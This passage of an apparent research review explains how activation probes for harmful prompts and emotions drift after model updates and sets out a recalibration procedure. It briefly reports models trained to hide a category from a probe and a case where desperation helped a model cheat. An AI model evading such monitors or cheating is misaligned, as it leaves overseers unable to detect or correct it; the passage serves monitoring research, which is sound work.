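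When the false-positive rate has moved, the simplest repair is to choose a new threshold from the stored prompts' new scores. In the nine comparisons where the researchers tried this, the average false-positive rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. The new threshold doesn't necessarily restore the detection rate, which was 40% before the first Mistral update and 35% after the repair.

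A more elaborate repair maps the new model's activations back onto the old model's and keeps the old probe. This restored the probe's ranking in all 111 of Duan's cases that needed a repair. But in Shire and Kim's comparisons, one version of the mapping left the false-positive rate off target by more than a factor of 1.5 every time, and a second version did so about half the time. A developer who uses such a mapping therefore still has to check the threshold.

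Keeping the threshold at the same percentile of live traffic is riskier. When the share of harmful prompts rose from 1% to 5%, this method raised the threshold so far that detection fell to between 20% and 32%. An emotion monitor recalibrated this way could become less sensitive as the state it measures becomes more common.

### What post-training did to Claude's emotion readings

The emotion results closest to these update tests come from Sofroniew and colleagues, who applied the same emotion vectors to Claude Sonnet 4.5 before and after post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. They took the readings at the last token before the reply. Post-training raised the readings for "brooding", "reflective", "vulnerable", "gloomy" and "sad", and lowered those for "playful", "exuberant", "enthusiastic", "spiteful" and "obstinate". Overall, the readings shifted towards unpleasant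 emotions with low arousal.

The shift from post-training was similar on neutral and emotionally challenging questions, with a correlation of r = 0.90 across emotions. A "gloomy" threshold set on the base model would therefore probably flag more neutral questions after post-training, and a "playful" threshold would flag fewer. A later round of training could have the same effect, on a smaller scale, on a threshold already in use.

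The type of training may affect whether a threshold still holds. In one Mistral model, 25 steps of fine-tuning on safety data raised the harm probe's false-positive rate to 21 times its target at the worst layer, compared with 1.6 times for general instructions. Training that changes a model's tone or character might also shift emotion readings more than training on code does, but no one has tested this.

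### A changed state, baseline or direction

A higher "gloomy" reading after an update need not mean that the model has become gloomier. Leaving out everything unrelated to the emotion, the reading is roughly

reading = v·m + s (v·u)

where v is the old emotion vector, m is the model's average activation on unemotional text, u is the direction in which the model now represents the emotion, and s is how strongly that representation is active. An update can change s, which is the state, or m, which sets the baseline, or u, the direction. The table starts from a baseline of 1, with s equal to 0 on a neutral question and 4 on a sad one, and v·u equal to 1.

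| What the update changes | Neutral question, old vector | Sad question, old vector | Sad question, new vector |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| State, on sad questions only (s rises by 2) | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| State, on all questions (s rises by 2) | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Baseline (v·m rises by 2) | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Direction (v·u falls to 0.5) | 1 | 3 | 5 |

If the developer extracts the vector again from the updated model and the new one separates labelled sad and neutral texts better than the old one does, the direction has probably changed.

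The third and fourth rows are identical, so we can't use these readings to distinguish a gloomier model from a higher baseline. Claude's shift is ambiguous in this way because it also appeared on neutral questions. But it was somewhat larger on challenging prompts, which a uniformly higher baseline would not explain. Some replies also changed in tone. In response to lavish praise, the base model wrote that it was "flattered", whereas the post-trained model wrote that such praise made it a bit uncomfortable. This suggests that part of the shift reflects how the model responds, but these examples came from prompts with large changes in the readings, so they don't show what happened on ordinary questions.

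One useful test is to run the old and new model versions on unemotional documents with no Assistant in them, such as tax forms. If the "gloomy" reading rises there as well, the baseline has probably moved. In another test, people rate both versions' replies to the same neutral questions without knowing which version wrote them. Researchers then subtract the extra "gloomy" component from the new model, and people rate its replies again. If the update changed the state, the new model should sound gloomier at first and return to the old tone after the subtraction. If only the baseline moved, the two versions should sound alike at first, and the subtraction should make the new one sound more cheerful than the old.

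Sofroniew and colleagues assumed that the vectors kept their meaning between the two model versions, without measuring whether the directions had changed. As support, they cited the correlation between the two versions' readings, which was 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on challenging ones. The assumption is plausible, but such correlations can be high simply because some probes give high readings on almost any text.

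Hollowell's study of Gemma 2 shows how large this effect can be. Average readings from one set of emotion probes had correlations above 0.99 between the base and instruction-tuned models at all three sizes. When each model's average activation was subtracted, the correlations fell to 0.83 for the smallest size, −0.12 for the middle one and 0.95 for the largest. The −0.12 doesn't prove that the directions changed in the middle model, because the vectors had not gone through the cleaning step, a few highly variable dimensions accounted for the disagreement, and the test used only neutral dialogues.

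Hollowell also found that tuning barely changed the similarities between emotion vectors, but this doesn't rule out a change in direction either. Suppose "sad" and "angry" point along (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an update rotates both by 90 degrees, to (0, 1) and (−1, 0). They are still at right angles, so their similarity is unchanged, but the old "sad" probe now reads zero for sadness and the old "angry" probe responds to it.

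A developer also can't reuse a correction from another model. In the largest Gemma 2 model, tuning lowered the readings for several guilt-related emotions and raised those for "resigned", "docile" and "nervous". These shifts were at most weakly related to Claude's, and their correlations with the shifts in the two smaller models were only 0.23 and 0.17.

### A procedure for recalibrating an emotion probe

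A developer could combine these tests into a routine for each new model version, with a shorter one between versions when traffic changes.

1. **Keep a trusted reference set.** This would contain unemotional messages from users who agreed to share them, along with emotional texts that people have labelled. The developer has to store the text itself, because old scores are no use for a new model. Opening messages are the most convenient, since they contain nothing that the old model wrote.

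2. **Count the flags on old and new text.** Suppose the old threshold flagged 1% of the stored unemotional messages in the old model and flags 3% of them in the new one. The model caused that rise, because the text is the same. If the new model also flags 5% of a fresh random sample of messages, the further rise comes from differences between the two sets of messages, including any increase in real emotion.

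3. **Extract the vectors again.** Running the same stories through the new model avoids adding a change of story corpus to the change of model. The developer can then compare the old and new vectors on the labelled texts. If the new model's activations have a different length, the old vectors can't be used at all.

4. **Set a new threshold.** A fresh random sample matches current traffic, but someone has to check its highest-scoring cases. In Shire and Kim's experiments, adding the ten highest-scoring harmful prompts to a reference set of 1,000 raised the threshold so much that the probe detected less than 2% of harmful prompts. A few melodramatic role-plays could similarly raise an emotion threshold above most of the replies it should flag.

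5. **Measure errors by language, length and task.** An average can hide a group in which the probe fails, as it did for long prompts with some of the Gemini probes. With its threshold set on ToxicChat, MTK detected 57% of jailbreaks in Llama-2 on average but only 3.4% of those translated into Zulu. Five languages, three ranges of length and four kinds of task make 60 groups. Limiting false positives to 1% in each, with 95% confidence, takes at least 299 harmless cases per group, or 17,940 in total.

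Only parts of this have been tried on emotion probes.

| Step | Evidence for emotion probes | Evidence for other targets |
|---|---|---|
| Count flags after an update | None found | Harmful prompts |
| Extract or train the probe again | Geometry compared in Gemma 2, but no error rates | Ranking recovered for four targets |
| Separate state, baseline and direction | Partial comparisons in Claude and Gemma 2 | Direction and baseline, but not state |
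| Set a new threshold | None found | Harmful prompts and jailbreaks |
| Measure errors by group | None found | Jailbreaks by type, cyberattacks by length |

A developer needs known positives to check whether the probe still catches real cases, because harmless messages can only show whether false positives have increased. Shire and Kim kept 47 to 99 labelled harmful prompts in each of three categories and ran them through models trained to hide one category from the probe. This test identified all eight cases in which the probe's detection rate had fallen by at least 10 percentage points on the more strongly altered models. At least five of these had passed both the AUROC check and a check on harmless scores. Shire and Kim designed the test after seeing the attacks' results, so it may work less well against new attacks.

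Texts labelled for the emotion they express can be reused across model versions, because a sad letter remains sad whichever model reads it. Labels for functional emotions don't carry over, because they describe the state of the model that produced the transcript. If an intervention showed that desperation helped make the old model cheat, that doesn't establish that the new model is in the same state when it processes the transcript. The developer has to run new sessions and repeat the interventions for every model version.
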